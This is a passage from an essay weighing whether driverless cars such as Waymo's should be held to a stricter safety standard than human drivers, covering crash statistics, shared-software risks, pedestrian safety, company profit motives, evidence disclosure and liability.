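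An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes the cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on this measure, which is more than people in China or South Korea demanded for injuries. Deaths are much harder to assess. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or roughly 90 million for each road death. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

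The evidence has other limits. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed in the IIHS study were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, though this cannot explain why there were fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues also warn that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", since the comparison includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. It therefore does not show how the cars compare with alert drivers.

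### Risks that an average can hide

A single average doesn't show how errors are distributed, and several arguments for a stricter standard depend on this. Machines that share the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Two of the Swedish women made this point about mammography, saying that one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. The reply is that the average number of victims may be no higher, and that one correction can fix every machine. But requiring a lower error rate may be justified if many failures at once do extra damage, as they would if a thousand taxis stalled during an earthquake and blocked a city's streets.

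Shared software also makes past performance a weaker guide to the future, because a bad update could make a whole fleet more dangerous overnight, whereas human driving changes slowly. This is a good reason to test each update, release it to a few cars first and watch the results, but it does not justify keeping a fleet off the road when it already has a much better safety record than human drivers.

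Machines also fail in ways that people don't expect. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Someone who favours a single standard can reply that the crash figures already include any harm from such errors, and that a death caused by an unusual error is no worse than any other. But the figures cover only the conditions the cars have driven in. A car that does well in Phoenix may do badly in snow, so it makes sense to require tests in snow before the company carries passengers in it.

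A regulator may also want a clear margin while evidence is limited. If human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance and the machine has 90, the difference could easily be luck, because such counts typically vary by about ten. The IIHS study compared 64 crashes with about 200, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. A regulator who requires this kind of margin is asking for better evidence, and a small improvement could meet the requirement after enough miles.

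A human driver with a perfect record still has to stop for school buses, and police can fine her if she doesn't, so requiring a driverless car to stop holds it to the same standard. A stricter standard might require companies to fix any dangerous fault they could fix cheaply, even if their cars already crash less than human drivers do. This seems fair, because engineers can correct a whole fleet far more easily than anyone can correct every careless driver, and companies wouldn't have to make the cars perfect before using them.

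Pedestrians can also complain that they never agreed to share the road with a company's experiment. They never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, and a safer car reduces the risk that others impose on them. But a car could be safer on average and still be more dangerous for pedestrians. Suppose the 40,000 deaths a year consist of 32,000 people in vehicles and 8,000 pedestrians and cyclists. If a new car cut deaths in the first group by 20%, or 6,400, but raised deaths in the second by 30%, or 2,400, it would save 4,000 lives a year overall, but it would make people in vehicles safer by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk.

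This supports a stricter limit on errors, requiring that a machine not make things worse for people who did not choose it. Waymo's cars seem to meet that requirement where they now operate, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

### Duties for companies that profit

A company gains from deploying its machine early, while other people may suffer from the machine's errors. Participants in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* feared that companies would act for purely economic reasons, which could lead to poorly validated data and discrimination against some groups of patients.

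The profit motive is a poor reason to demand a lower error rate from machines than from people. Taxi firms and drug companies also profit from risky products, and an injury is no worse because somebody made money from it. The profit motive is a better reason to have outsiders check the company's claims and to make the company pay for the harm its product causes.

The company also controls most of the evidence. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal order against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method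 can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

Crash rates are only one kind of evidence. *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), based on 50 interviews with people who develop or study the cars, contrasts "safety-in-numbers", which offers statistics to the public, with "safety-by-design", which starts from the difficulty of proving that a car is safe. Waymo says that its crash figures do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It judges that before each release using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are reasonable. Companies could be required to let independent experts examine their safety cases without being required to have fewer crashes.

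The last argument for a stricter standard is that a machine cannot answer for its errors in person. A bereaved family can ask a human driver what happened, and may want to see the driver punished. Whether machines leave a real responsibility gap is disputed, but a lower error rate would not close one, because the family still could not question the car. It is also hard to see how having a person to blame could be worth 4,000 lives a year. It would help the family if the company had to explain the crash, hand over its records and pay compensation without a long lawsuit.

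Extra duties can also lead to deaths if they delay a better machine. In the same illustration, 4,000 more people would die during a year of additional tests before full use, so the tests would have to prevent at least as many deaths to make up for the delay. Monitoring, disclosure and compensation apply mostly after a machine is in use, so a regulator can require much of all three without keeping it off the road.
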